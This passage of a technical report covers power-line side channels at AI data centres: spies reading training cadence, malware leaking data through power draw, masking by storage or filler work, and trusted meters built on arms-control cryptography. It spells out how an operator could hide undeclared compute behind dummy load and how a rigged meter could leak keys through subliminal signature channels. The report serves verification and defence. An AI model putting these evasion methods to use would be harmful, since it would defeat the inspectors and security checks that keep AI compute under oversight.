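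Other attacks try to recover the text itself. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that reconstructs users' text from how a model distributes tokens among its specialised sub-networks. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about extracting prompts and answers from models on local devices.

### From one chip to a data centre

None of these three studies measured a full rack of chips, and there is good reason to doubt that their results carry over to a whole site. If a one-second iteration runs through each of a model's 100 layers twice, each pass through a layer takes about five milliseconds. The chips' power supplies blur any fluctuation shorter than about 50 milliseconds before it reaches the facility's cables, so a spy on the supply line could count iterations but probably not layers. A spy picking up signals through the air would face thousands of chips transmitting on similar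 frequencies at once, and would probably have to be inside the building to get within six metres of one.

The more plausible threat at close range is a planted sensor, for instance one hidden in a rack's power supply before delivery. Gargiulo and Kulp's tests suggest that the sensor wouldn't have to be very fast.

Malicious software on an isolated network could also send data to a spy who monitors the power cable, by varying a computer's power draw. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an experiment that reached 1,000 bits a second with software alone. At that rate, a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take almost 18 years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second, and 450 kilobytes of source code would take an hour.

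That is plenty for some secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a few lines of code can convey some of the methods that give a lab its lead. It also found that experts rated human routes, such as informants and careless conversation, as highly feasible for every class of adversary. A spy with a source on the research team would mostly use a power sensor to check what the source reports.

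### What the security standards require

Governments have dealt with such leaks for decades. TEMPEST is the US name for standards against spying through electromagnetic, electrical and acoustic leakage. The danger became public in 1985, when the researcher Wim van Eck showed that someone with an antenna outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen inside.

RAND defined five security levels in its 2024 report on protecting model weights (parameters). Level 4 includes protection of stored weights against "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". Level 5 adds stronger measures against side channels, such as noise injection and time delays. RAND's overview lists both sets of measures under weight storage, so they are meant to prevent theft of the model. A lab could meet both while its power supply line still revealed when it was training. RAND judged at the time that no lab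 could yet achieve Level 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out levels for protecting the research methods behind the models, and the top two include isolated facilities with "emanation shielding".

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is more direct about power. It requires TEMPEST countermeasures in every area that handles protected models, including the provision that "dedicated power conditioning prevents power-line analysis", which a later control repeats in almost the same words. Both passages refer to a 1992 US government document on TEMPEST, but neither gives a frequency range, a required signal reduction or a type of equipment. An appendix leaves open which TEMPEST zone class applies, how to isolate power and cooling shared by several protected areas, and how much the shielded racks must weaken a signal.

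The missing frequency range matters because equipment that blocks signals at thousands of cycles a second can let the rhythm of training iterations through unchanged. A lab could install such equipment in good faith and still reveal every training step on its power supply line.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists hardening AI chips against side channels among the critical but neglected areas that governments should fund.

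### Shielding and filters

Metal shielding stops radio emissions. According to MIRI, a millimetre of steel absorbs nearly all of the signal at 800 megahertz, so the leaks are through doors, cable openings and air vents. Enclosures that meet the US National Security Agency's specification weaken signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop the leak they measured at a distance. It would do little against their close probe, because an attacker using one is already inside the shield.

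The steel for a shielded enclosure around eight racks costs only a few hundred dollars. Getting enough air, water and electricity through it without leaving gaps is difficult, and maintenance takes longer because staff have to open and reseal the enclosure. Slowly changing magnetic fields still pass through thin metal, and a shield does not mask the current in the supply cable.

A power-line filter deals with the cable, but only at high frequencies. It has to let the mains frequency through, which is 60 Hz in North America, and that is also where the cadence is. If the load rises and falls *f* times a second by a fraction *m*, the current is proportional to

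(1 + *m* cos 2π*ft*) cos 2π60*t*

A 60 Hz current whose strength rises and falls at a frequency *f* is the same as a steady 60 Hz current plus two weaker ones at 60 − *f* and 60 + *f* Hz. A variation that repeats every second therefore appears at 59 and 61 Hz, and no practical filter can remove those frequencies and still deliver power at 60 Hz.

Commercial TEMPEST filters let through even more than that, and MIRI found that they typically pass signals up to the kilohertz range. In its example, with 64 power cables for eight racks and a filter that passes everything below 10 kilohertz, a deliberate transmitter could still send at least 640 kilobits a second. MIRI proposes injecting random noise into each cable, which it estimates would cut the rate to tens of bits a second per cable.

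MIRI estimates that enclosures, filters and jammers for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Filters are probably the largest item, since manufacturers build them mostly by hand and to order. This rough estimate comes from three weeks of research on a different problem, how to stop a cheating operator from smuggling data past an inspector's monitors. A leak of a few kilobits a second is acceptable for that purpose but not for protecting encryption keys, so a lab that needs to protect its keys would have to spend more.

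### Power conditioning, batteries and capacitors

Power conditioning equipment cleans up or rebuilds the electricity supply. One common type of UPS converts the incoming alternating current to direct current and back again. This blocks much of the fast noise in both directions, but the conversion loses a few per cent of the power. It doesn't normally hide the cadence, because the UPS draws whatever power the computers need at each moment and uses its battery only during a grid fault.

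To flatten the cadence, the storage has to charge during every dip and discharge during every peak. The amount of energy involved is small. Take the job on 50,000 chips that alternates between 35 and 7 MW, and assume that the two phases each last half a second. The average is 21 MW, so the storage has to supply 14 MW for half a second at a time:

14 MW × 0.5 s = 7 megajoules, or about 1.9 kilowatt-hours

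That is less than a household uses in a day. The expensive part is delivering and absorbing 14 MW on demand, 86,400 times a day. Capacitors withstand this cycling much better than batteries, which wear out with use.

Storage does little to hide a run that lasts for days. Hiding a 21 MW run for one day would take about 500 megawatt-hours of storage, roughly 260,000 times as much as smoothing one cycle. Even if the power draw is perfectly flat during a run, a spy can therefore still see it rise when the run starts and fall when it ends.

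The flattening also has to be very thorough, because a spy can record for weeks. In steady background noise, the smallest regular swing a spy can detect shrinks with the square root of the recording time. If the equipment makes the swing 100 times smaller, a spy who previously needed five minutes of recording needs 10,000 times as long, or about 35 days. Large training runs can last that long. The 35-day estimate assumes a cadence that never drifts, but a real run's cadence does, so the spy would need even longer.

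### Chip settings and dummy load

Some smoothing can be done in the chips. A minimum power floor keeps a chip drawing power while it waits for data, and a ramp limit makes its power draw change gradually. Because these settings reduce the swings at their source, the swings are smaller in the building's internal wiring too. The settings need no extra equipment, but they waste energy and add heat that the cooling system must remove. Filling the dips in the 50,000-chip job completely would raise its average draw from 21 to 35 MW. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 14 MW would cost about $6 million a year.

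Lowering a chip's maximum power narrows the swing from above instead. It saves energy but slows the training down.

Neither setting is likely to do much against the attacks on single chips. Xiao and colleagues read memory traffic, and Horvath and colleagues read the flipping of individual bits, which continues even when total power is steady. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) surveys defences against this finer leakage, such as added noise and circuits whose activity depends less on the data. Such circuits must be designed into the chip, so a lab can't add them to chips it already owns.

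Dummy load can mask power changes that last seconds as well as those that last days. Filling the short dips with dummy work has the same effect as a power floor and uses about as much energy. Between runs, dummy load can keep the site at full power so that outsiders can't see when training starts or stops. At a 35 MW site, this takes up to 840 megawatt-hours per idle day. A lab would rather fill the gap with useful work, such as inference or small experiments, which hides the schedule just as well. Either way, the total power draw still reveals the size of the site.

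Xiao and colleagues suggest defending against their own attack by running dummy inference on the chip alongside the real model, which slows the real model down. They also suggest jamming the radio band, but Wi-Fi uses the same frequencies.

### On-site generation

A site that generates its own electricity has no power line outside the fence and leaves no load record with a utility, so a spy would have to look at its fuel use instead. If gas turbines turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, they burn gas at a rate of about 88 MW to supply a 35 MW load, and the gas company's meter readings track the site's average load. The exhaust heat may also be visible to a thermal camera.

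Gas use is probably too slow a measure to show the cadence. But the power swings become a bigger problem inside the site, because a few local generators have much less spinning mass than a national grid to absorb them. An operator who leaves the grid for secrecy would therefore need more storage or filler work just to keep the generators stable.

### Smoothing for the grid

Many operators will install smoothing equipment for reasons unrelated to spying. Kimpson and colleagues note that data-centre and grid operators already treat swings in power draw as an engineering control problem. Choukse and colleagues warn that swings at certain frequencies can physically damage grid equipment. They compare fixes in software, in the chips and in the building's power system, and recommend a combination.

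Satisfying a utility can take much less smoothing than hiding from a spy. The table applies Southern Company's 10 MW limit to two versions of the 50,000-chip job, both of which peak at 35 MW and spend equal time at high and low power. The first has the 80% dip from Jensen and colleagues' example, and the second has Ko and Zhu's average dip of 30%. The last two columns show how much the average draw would rise if the operator used only power floors or filler work.

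| Dip | Swing | To meet the 10 MW limit | To remove the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28 MW | 6 MW (29%) | 14 MW (67%) |
| 30% | 10.5 MW | Nothing | 5.25 MW (18%) |

The job with the shallower dip already complies, but anyone with a meter on the supply line could still count its iterations. Even after smoothing, the job with the deeper dip could still swing by almost 16 MW.

Alberta's rule may be much stricter. If its limit of 10 MW a minute applies within each second, and not just to the average over the minute, the load can change by only about 83 kW in half a second. The 28 MW swing would have to shrink by a factor of more than 300. An operator who met that limit would also hide most of the cadence from a spy, even without intending to.

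## Which masking measures blind the inspector and which do not

Smoothing equipment installed for a utility can hide the cadence from an inspector at the grid connection as well as from a spy. Other masking measures hinder only the spy, and few measures make all three of the inspector's questions harder to answer. The table assumes one trusted meter on the site's supply cable.

| Measure | What kind of work ran? | How much work ran? | Are there undeclared sites? |
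|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding and emanation filters | Cadence remains | No change | No change |
| Lower power caps on the chips | Swing shrinks but remains | Energy per operation changes | No change |
| Storage outside the racks | Cadence disappears from the supply cable but remains on the chips' side | Total almost unchanged | Can disguise a small site |
| Storage inside the racks | Cadence shrinks or disappears everywhere outside the rack | Total almost unchanged | Can disguise a small site |
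| Power floors and filler work on the chips | Cadence shrinks or disappears everywhere | Extra energy can cover hidden work | Load grows, so the site is easier to notice |
| Dummy load between runs | Start and end of a run disappear | Extra energy can cover hidden work | Load grows, so the site is easier to notice |
| Unmetered on-site generation | Cadence remains if the grid still supplies the swings | Total reads too low | Site can vanish from utility records |

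### Filters and shielding

A site-level inspector loses almost no information when a lab follows the existing emanation standards, because TEMPEST filters work at frequencies far above the cadence. The datasheet for ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Commercial and Defense Tempest Powerline Filters* lists a loss of 100 decibels from 14 kilohertz to 40 gigahertz. The trade magazine Power Systems Design describes filters for a building's mains cables that pass 0 to 50 Hz and block signals from 10 or 100 kilohertz upward. The cadence, which appears right beside the mains frequency, passes through all of these filters.

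The filters remove fast signals that could carry text or encryption keys, but a site-level inspector doesn't need those signals to detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp's clamp uses faster signals, but it sits on a chip's own cable, where it measures them before they reach any filter at the building's wall. Filters can also help an inspector by making it harder for a cheating operator to smuggle data out through the power cables, which is why MIRI studied them.

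The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues may conflict with inspection, depending on how a lab interprets its power-conditioning requirement. Filters alone leave the cadence of the power draw visible to both the inspector and the spy. Preventing all power-line analysis requires flattening that cadence with energy storage or filler work.

### Storage

Take a site that draws 100 MW for 65% of each one-second cycle and 70 MW for the other 35%. Its average load is

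0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5 MW

To keep the grid supply flat at 89.5 MW, the storage must absorb 19.5 MW whenever the chips drop to 70 MW, and give back 10.5 MW while they draw 100 MW. The energy is the same in both directions:

19.5 MW × 0.35 s = 10.5 MW × 0.65 s ≈ 6.8 MJ, or 1.9 kWh

The site therefore needs very little storage capacity, but the equipment must handle 19.5 MW. Hiding a 30 MW drop that lasts a whole day would take 720 megawatt-hours, about 380,000 times as much storage, so the start and end of a run stay visible.

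Masking with storage hardly changes the site's total energy use. If a tenth of the energy that passes through the storage is lost, the site draws about 0.7 MW more on average, less than 1% of its load. An inspector can still compare the total with the declared work almost as well as before, though that comparison was already imprecise.

Partial smoothing barely reduces the inspector's ability to detect runs. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, suppressing half of the swing lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most two percentage points, and only near-total suppression hid about half of the runs. In the 100 MW example, the main frequency component of the load is about 17 MW, so removing 41% of the swing would satisfy Southern Company's 10 MW cap. The inspector would probably still find the run after that reduction, but smoothing enough to meet Alberta's stricter limit could hide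 it.

Storage can help a small undeclared site more. Parshall's screening of business meters relies on training sites drawing nearly constant power day and night. With a 156 kWh battery, a 26 kW site could instead draw 39 kW by day and 13 kW by night. The battery would probably cost little compared with the chips. The site's average draw would then be 67% of its peak, so a flat profile would no longer give it away.

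### Dummy load and unmetered generators

Filling the dips in the 100 MW example with dummy work would raise the average load by 10.5 MW. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $4.6 million a year. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale*, which estimates tens of millions a year for a gigawatt site.

Storage is not clearly cheaper than dummy work. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted prototype that buffers up to 10 kW and costs $3,500 in parts. At that price, equipment for 100 MW would cost $35 million, as much as seven or eight years of dummy work. An operator who doesn't expect an inspector may well choose the dummy work, which is worse for verification.

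The filler program that Ardestani and colleagues describe is easy to install, and engineers turn it on with a single setting. It sends a constant stream of instructions to the chip's matrix-multiplication units. It backs off when its instructions slow down, because the slowdown means the real work needs the same hardware. The program can draw nearly 800 W per chip and slows training by less than 3%.

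It is less clear whether filler work blinds the tracker. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses completely, but in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation no amount of filler hid a run. Both findings could be right, because Meta used filler to protect the grid, and a swing too small to cause problems for a utility could still show up in a long recording. The simulation also included small training runs without filler, whose cadence may have become easier to detect once the main run was flat. A test at a real site with the filler switched on would settle the question.

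Dummy load clearly weakens an energy check, however. The hidden-compute bound contains an overhead term, (*B*₂ − *B*₁)/(*qM*), for the energy that the inspector can't attribute to computation. For one A100 running for one second, *B*₂ − *B*₁ is 41 joules and *qM* is 159 joules. Suppose the operator may run up to *W* watts of dummy load per chip, and the inspector can't tell whether it is on. A cheating operator could switch it off and use the energy for hidden work, so the overhead term grows to

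(41 + *W*) / 159

Filling the dips in the 100 MW example adds 10.5% of the peak power. For an A100 that draws about 370 W when busy, this is roughly 40 W and raises the term from 0.26 to 0.51. The table shows how this changes the bounds that Kimpson and colleagues calculated. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition added | Bound without dummy load | Bound with 40 W of undisclosed dummy load |
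|---|---|---|
| Number format confirmed | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Declared work rerun at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured AI workloads | 0.071 | 0.12 |
| Overhead limited to that of a chip in use | 0.059 | 0.11 |

The tightest bounds weaken most because they are mostly overhead, which makes up about 70% of the 0.059 bound. At 277 W of dummy load per chip, energy no longer limits the hidden work. The bound reaches 2, which is all the work the chip could do in its fast 8-bit format if it ran nothing else. That dummy load would take about three-quarters of a busy A100's power, and Meta's filler can draw a similar share on its newer chips.

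By Parshall's figures, the 10.5 MW in the example could power about 6,500 H100 chips and their cooling. Those chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about eight months. An operator could put them in an undeclared hall on the same supply cable and tell the inspector that the extra power was filler work. The filler itself could also be useful computation. Choukse and colleagues consider using a low-priority job as filler, though saving and restoring the job's state would delay the smoothing and slow the main run.

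Some chips now produce dummy load automatically. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a "power burner" that keeps a chip's power constant when its work stops. If the work doesn't resume, the burner reduces the power gradually. The burner makes it harder to tell when a run ends and adds energy that an inspector would have to account for.

An unmetered generator loosens the bound differently. If it supplies *G* joules that the inspector's meter doesn't record, the operator can do up to *G*/*q* more hidden operations. The energy test rejects only totals that are too high, so a total that is too low will pass.

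### Moving the meter behind the storage

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an inspector facing a flat supply line should place a meter between the storage and the chips, where the load is still uneven. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage can flatten the load only by charging and discharging at the cadence. In the 100 MW example, the meter on the supply cable would show a steady 89.5 MW while the one on the storage alternated between charging at 19.5 MW and discharging at 10.5 MW. If the two meters share a clock, the inspector can reconstruct the chips' load by addition:

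load on the chips' side = power from the grid + power discharged by the storage

The last term is negative while the storage is charging.

Energy storage at the edge of the site can hide the power signature from spies without blinding the inspector. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes storage in this position, with supercapacitors for fast changes and batteries for slower ones. A spy on the public power line would record a flat load, while the inspector could meter the cable between the storage and the server halls, inside the fence but outside the halls. One or a few meters might be enough. The operator would have to guard that cable, because it would still carry the fluctuations.

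A meter on the chips' side also captures power from unmetered generators upstream, since it records all the power that reaches the chips. A meter on the storage would miss that power, and the operator could install a second store without declaring it. The inspector could look for such additions by checking that the declared sources add up to the power used in the halls plus normal losses.

That check is only as accurate as the meters' calibration. Ardestani and colleagues found that the sensors in Meta's rack power supplies consistently read higher than an oscilloscope measuring the same input. At a 100 MW site, an unexplained 1% difference is enough to power about 600 H100s and their cooling.

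Moving the meter doesn't help against power floors or filler work, because they smooth the power draw of the chips themselves. A fast clamp on each chip's cable might still detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp's clamp mostly detected training hidden behind decoy inference, which resembles filler work, but they did not test it with a filler program like Meta's.

An operator who expects inspections could avoid the problem by using storage at the edge of the site and leaving the filler off. If it also needs dummy load, it could use separate resistors with their own meter, so that the inspector can subtract the resistors' energy use from the total. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a trusted on-site reading of the overhead would lower their tightest bound from 0.059 to 0.030.

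### When the storage is inside the racks

Manufacturers are now putting storage inside the racks, which makes this solution much harder to apply. In NVIDIA's GB300 system, capacitors fill about half the volume of the rack's power supplies and hold 65 joules per chip. When NVIDIA tested the new supplies on a rack training a language model, the swings in the rack's input power largely disappeared and peak input power fell by 30%. Power still fluctuated on the rack's internal direct-current supply, but a clamp on the cable outside would have recorded little of that fluctuation.

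The capacitors may not hide every run. If each chip accounts for 1,200 W of the peak in the 100 MW example, flattening one cycle takes about 82 joules per chip, more than the 65 available. Faster cycles need less storage and slower ones need more:

| Cadence | Storage needed per chip | Do 65 joules suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Hz | 55 joules | Yes |
| 1.0 Hz | 82 joules | No |
| 0.5 Hz | 164 joules | No |

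An inspector with a meter outside the rack might therefore still find slow runs and runs with deep dips, but shouldn't rely on this, because the next generation of racks could easily hold more capacitors. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) calls rack-level storage "technically mature and effective", though its capacitors cannot cover changes that last minutes. An operator could add equipment similar to the rack-mounted prototype from Jensen and colleagues, which works with any training job and needs no software changes.

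Storage can sit even closer to the chips. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes capacitors inside the servers that absorb disturbances lasting microseconds to milliseconds. A one-second cycle is far too long for these capacitors to hide, so a meter on the rack's internal supply would still record it.

Such a meter is harder to install than a clamp on a supply cable. Someone has to open the rack, and the usual transformer-type clamp doesn't work on direct current, so the inspector needs another kind of sensor. Fully covering a site like Meta's would also take more than 2,000 of these meters.

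The inspector could meter a random sample of the racks, because a large synchronous run shows the same cadence in every rack it uses. If a run occupies 10% of the racks, the chance that a sample of *n* racks includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 95% at 29 racks. But an operator who knows which racks have meters can run the training on others, so the inspector would have to move the meters without warning, or install them in every rack and read a random selection.

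Either plan means sending people into the most protected part of the site. The draft SL5 standard calls such areas Red Zones and lets only staff with its highest clearance enter them unescorted. Everyone else, including equipment vendors, needs a constant escort, and the operator logs everything they do. An inspector from a rival state would presumably face at least the same restrictions. The standard also bans wireless devices in Red Zones, so the readings would have to leave by cable through the shielded walls.

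With rack meters, the operator also gives up more information. A meter behind storage at the edge of the site shows one combined load, but rack meters could show how the lab divides its chips among jobs, when each job stalls and which racks work together. A spy who stole these readings from the inspector would learn more about the lab's work than from a sensor on the power line, without having to enter the site.

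## Building a meter that the operator and the inspector both trust

Any meter an inspector places will sit on wiring that the operator installed and can reach at any hour, so the inspector worries about false readings. The operator worries that the meter could be used for spying, because it is a sealed electronic box from a possibly hostile state, it connects to the outside world, and it is attached to a cable that carries traces of the chips' work.

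The obvious remedy for each side's fear makes the other side's worse. If opening the meter destroys it, the operator can't alter the readings but also can't check what is inside. Encryption keeps third parties from reading the meter's messages, but it also keeps the operator from seeing what information leaves the site.

Nobody has publicly shown a trusted meter working in an AI data centre. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to develop suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a clamp of the kind an inspector could own, but only on one chip. They add that real use would require a tamper-resistant readout and probably a regulator's continuous presence on site. Nuclear treaty monitors have worked on the same two fears since the early 1970s, and most of the parts for a trusted meter could come from their work.

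### Seismic data that both sides could read

In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was designing unattended seismic stations to be placed on Soviet soil to check compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Simmons, a Sandia cryptographer, recalls the problem in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*. The Soviet hosts had to be able to read every message, because otherwise the United States could have sent out something other than seismic data. The United States had to be sure that the hosts could not forge a message, because otherwise a record without explosions would not have been evidence of compliance.

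The ciphers of the time used the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who could read a message could also forge one. In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise. The station would send its data unencrypted and add a short encrypted tag that depended on the whole message. US banks later used a very similar method for electronic transfers. It cuts the message into blocks *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, and processes them in order:

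*c*ᵢ = *E*(*b*ᵢ ⊕ *c*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *E* is encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ compares two bit strings and writes a 1 wherever they differ. *c*₀ is a secret starting value, and the last *c* is the tag. Changing any bit of the message changes the tag unpredictably. In the banks' version the tag has 64 bits, so a forger without the key has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of guessing it.

The hosts could read the data at once, but they could check the tag only after the United States gave them the key. If the key produced the tag they had recorded, they could be confident that the tag contained no secret message. To hide one, the United States would have had to find a key that turned that particular data into a chosen tag, which is as hard as breaking the cipher. Using a new key for each block of data would shorten the wait to roughly the time a signal takes to make a round trip by satellite.

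Public-key cryptography removed the wait. The sender signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't work out the private key. In Simmons's design, the station signs each batch of data together with its station number, the time and a message number. The hosts can hold the message in a buffer and check it before releasing it. The private key stays in the borehole with the seismometers, and the equipment erases it if anyone tampers with the package.

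Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes the hardware built on these ideas. The hardware authenticated data in one-second blocks without encrypting them, so the host country could read everything immediately. Raising the package from the borehole destroyed the keys, and a shield blocked attempts to read them by radiation. The unit changed keys automatically and held enough to last several years.

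The United States still knew its own station's private key and could have forged evidence of a test, so the Soviet Union could have dismissed genuine evidence as a forgery. Sandia solved this with a chain of three signing devices, one each from the host, the monitoring country and a neutral party. Each party keeps its own private key secret and shares the public key with the others. A forger would need all three private keys, and the host can't discredit old messages by publishing its own private key. If the host and the neutral party conspire, the monitoring country still knows which messages are authentic but can't prove it to anyone else.

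In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons drew from this the general rule that each party needs to trust only the part of the system it supplied. The rule protects data only after the sensor has recorded it. Simmons assumes that nobody feeds the sensor a false signal, which is a much riskier assumption for a current clamp on a power cable than for a seismometer deep in the ground.

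### A hidden message in a valid signature

Simmons found a serious flaw in this kind of arrangement while studying a plan for counting missiles. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998; retold in ScienceBlogs, 2018), the United States was considering in 1978 how to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each silo would have a sealed unit with missile sensors, a transmitter and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. Simmons realised that the module could hide extra information in the American replies and so reveal the missiles' locations. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

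The US National Security Agency accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. According to Simmons, the plan was dropped because of its cost. Some details are uncertain, and one reader of the blog suspects that Simmons named the wrong missile.

Simmons used the term "subliminal channel" for a way to hide a message inside a valid signature. The simplest version, described in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), uses two private keys whose signatures both pass the same public check. Signing with one key means 0 and signing with the other means 1. The host sees a correct signature either way, but the intended recipient knows both keys and can tell which one was used.

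Common signature schemes leave room for far more than one bit because they use a new random number for each signature. In the scheme of the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, a hidden message can simply replace that number. A toy example with small numbers shows how. Suppose a meter has the private key 7 and needs to sign a reading of 11. It picks a number *r* and calculates *x*, the remainder when 5ʳ is divided by 23. It then finds the *y* for which

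7*x* + *ry* and 11 leave the same remainder when divided by 22

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). The public key is 17, the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23. To check the signature, the operator calculates 17ˣ × *x*ʸ and confirms that dividing it by 23 leaves a remainder of 22, the same as for 5¹¹.

| | *r* | *x* | *y* | Operator's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest meter, random *r* | 5 | 20 | 5 | 22 |
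| Rigged meter hiding the number 3 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 22 |

Both signatures pass. A recipient who knows the private key can recover *r* from the rigged meter's signature. Since 7*x* is 70, *ry* must leave the same remainder as 11 − 70 when divided by 22, which is 7. With *y* = 17, *r* is 3, because 3 × 17 = 51 also leaves 7. In real use the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and the operator has no practical way to tell a hidden message from a random number.

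Simmons showed that the hidden message could be as long as the open one. By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. At that rate, a power meter that signed its readings once a second could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under two seconds and 450 kilobytes of source code in five hours, while reporting only true readings.

Signing once a day instead of once a second would limit the leak to about 200 bits a day, but the inspector would have to wait a day for a reading with proof of origin. A better remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, because the meter then has no random number to replace. Keeping the private key from everyone, including the inspector, also helps, since the recipient in the ElGamal example needs the key to recover *r*. But this is not enough on its own, because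 a rigged meter could generate a key that its maker can predict, or try one random number after another until the last few digits of the signature encode part of a message.

Current treaty-monitoring equipment would need changes for this reason. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia protocol for door switches, motion detectors and cameras. The protocol signs all data at the source, numbers each message and destroys the private key when it detects tampering. Its signature algorithm, ECDSA, uses a new random number for each signature, which is a problem for an operator worried about leaks, though not for an inspector worried about forgery.

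### What the operator, the inspector and third states may read

The inspector must be able to confirm that each reading came from the right meter, at the stated time, with none missing. A signature, a clock and a message number do this. The operator must be able to read each message before it leaves the site, and a foreign intelligence service that taps the line must not. These needs are compatible if the steps come in the right order:

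1. The meter signs the readings and passes them to the operator unencrypted.
2. The operator's own equipment checks the format and the signature, and compares the readings with those of a second meter on the same cable.
3. The operator's equipment encrypts the message with a key shared with the inspector, and sends it.
4. The inspector decrypts it and checks the signature and the message number.

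If the meter itself encrypted the readings with a key that the operator didn't have, the operator would have to let out data that nobody on site could read. Four 16-bit readings a second add up to almost 700 kilobytes a day, which could contain anything. An operator might accept that for a meter far from anything secret, but not for one on a cable that malicious software inside the site could use to send out data. The operator would have to trust the meter's maker completely, which a trusted meter is meant to make unnecessary.

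The inspector loses little by letting the operator see the readings, because the operator can measure the same cable anyway. This is not true of every safeguards device. Coram, Hymel and colleagues warn in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* that an adversary who can just view a monitoring device's messages may weaken the inspectors' ability to validate an operator's declarations. For instance, an operator who saw a camera's pictures would learn which corners of the room it misses.

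An operator who sees the readings first could also withhold an awkward one and blame a broken line. The message numbers would show that a message was missing, but not why. An agreement would therefore need to set a deadline for each message and a limit on how many may go missing.

A rigged meter could hide other data in readings that are in plain view. The last four bits of a 16-bit reading may be little more than noise, and replacing them would make room for about 170 kilobytes of hidden data a day. The operator can prevent most of this by requiring the meter to round its readings before signing them. How much of the remaining information the inspector should receive is a separate choice, and a pass-or-fail result would reveal the least.

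### Building the meter and choosing which units to use

The meter should be as simple as possible, with a current sensor, a filter, a converter that turns the signal into numbers, and a small processor that signs them. It needs no radio and no way to install new software. Both sides should have the full drawings and the program. The operator's engineers will take units apart anyway, so the meter's security has to depend on its private key and not on a secret design.

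Host certification means that the operator or its government examines and accepts the meter before installation. The chips are the hardest part to examine. Scanning a chip's layout to confirm that it matches the published design is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Older chips with larger features are easier to check under a microscope, and a meter that takes a few readings a second doesn't need a modern chip. Haddal, DeLand and colleagues argue in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* for dealing with such digital risks throughout the equipment's life.

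Examining a unit thoroughly usually destroys it, so the operator can't check the ones that will go into service. Random selection gets around this. Suppose the inspector delivers *n* identical meters, and both sides draw lots for the *u* units to install. The operator takes all the others apart. If the inspector has rigged one of them, the chance that it ends up in service is

*u* / *n*

and otherwise the operator finds it, provided the examination is good enough. Rigging more units only makes discovery more likely, because a single rigged unit on the workbench gives the inspector away.

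To keep the chance of a rigged unit in service at 5%, the inspector must deliver 20 meters for each one installed. A site with a single meter behind its storage would need 20, and a site like Meta's, with 60 main switchboards, would need 1,200. At a few hundred dollars in parts per meter, even 1,200 might be affordable next to the price of the chips. Rack meters at the same site would raise the number to about 46,000, which is another reason for an operator to keep storage out of the racks.

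Both sides have to take part in the draw that selects the meters. An inspector who controlled it could get a rigged unit installed, and an operator who controlled it and had bribed someone at the factory could get one installed that reports false readings. The inspector should also take a few units home to examine. The chosen meters should generate their private keys only after the draw, so that nobody can copy a key beforehand. The operator could supply part of the random input, which would make the key harder for the maker to predict.

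Another option is a chain like Sandia's, in which the operator, the inspector and a neutral party could each put their own meter on the cable and sign the same record. This would settle arguments about forgery, but the operator would have to examine two foreign devices instead of one.

### Sealing, calibration and signing

After the draw, both sides should seal each unit and stay with it until it is installed on the cable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long used seals and has reported more than 23,000 of them at nuclear facilities, along with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Its newer cameras have tamper-indicating housings, and their long-lasting batteries keep them recording if the power is cut.

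The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a loop of wire closed by a copper and brass cap with unique markings on its inside surfaces. The agency has also introduced a seal that an inspector can check on the spot with a handheld device. In a data centre, such a seal would never have to leave the building, though the operator would want to examine the handheld device too. Because a seal only shows afterwards that someone opened the box, the meter also needs sensors that erase the key as soon as it is opened.

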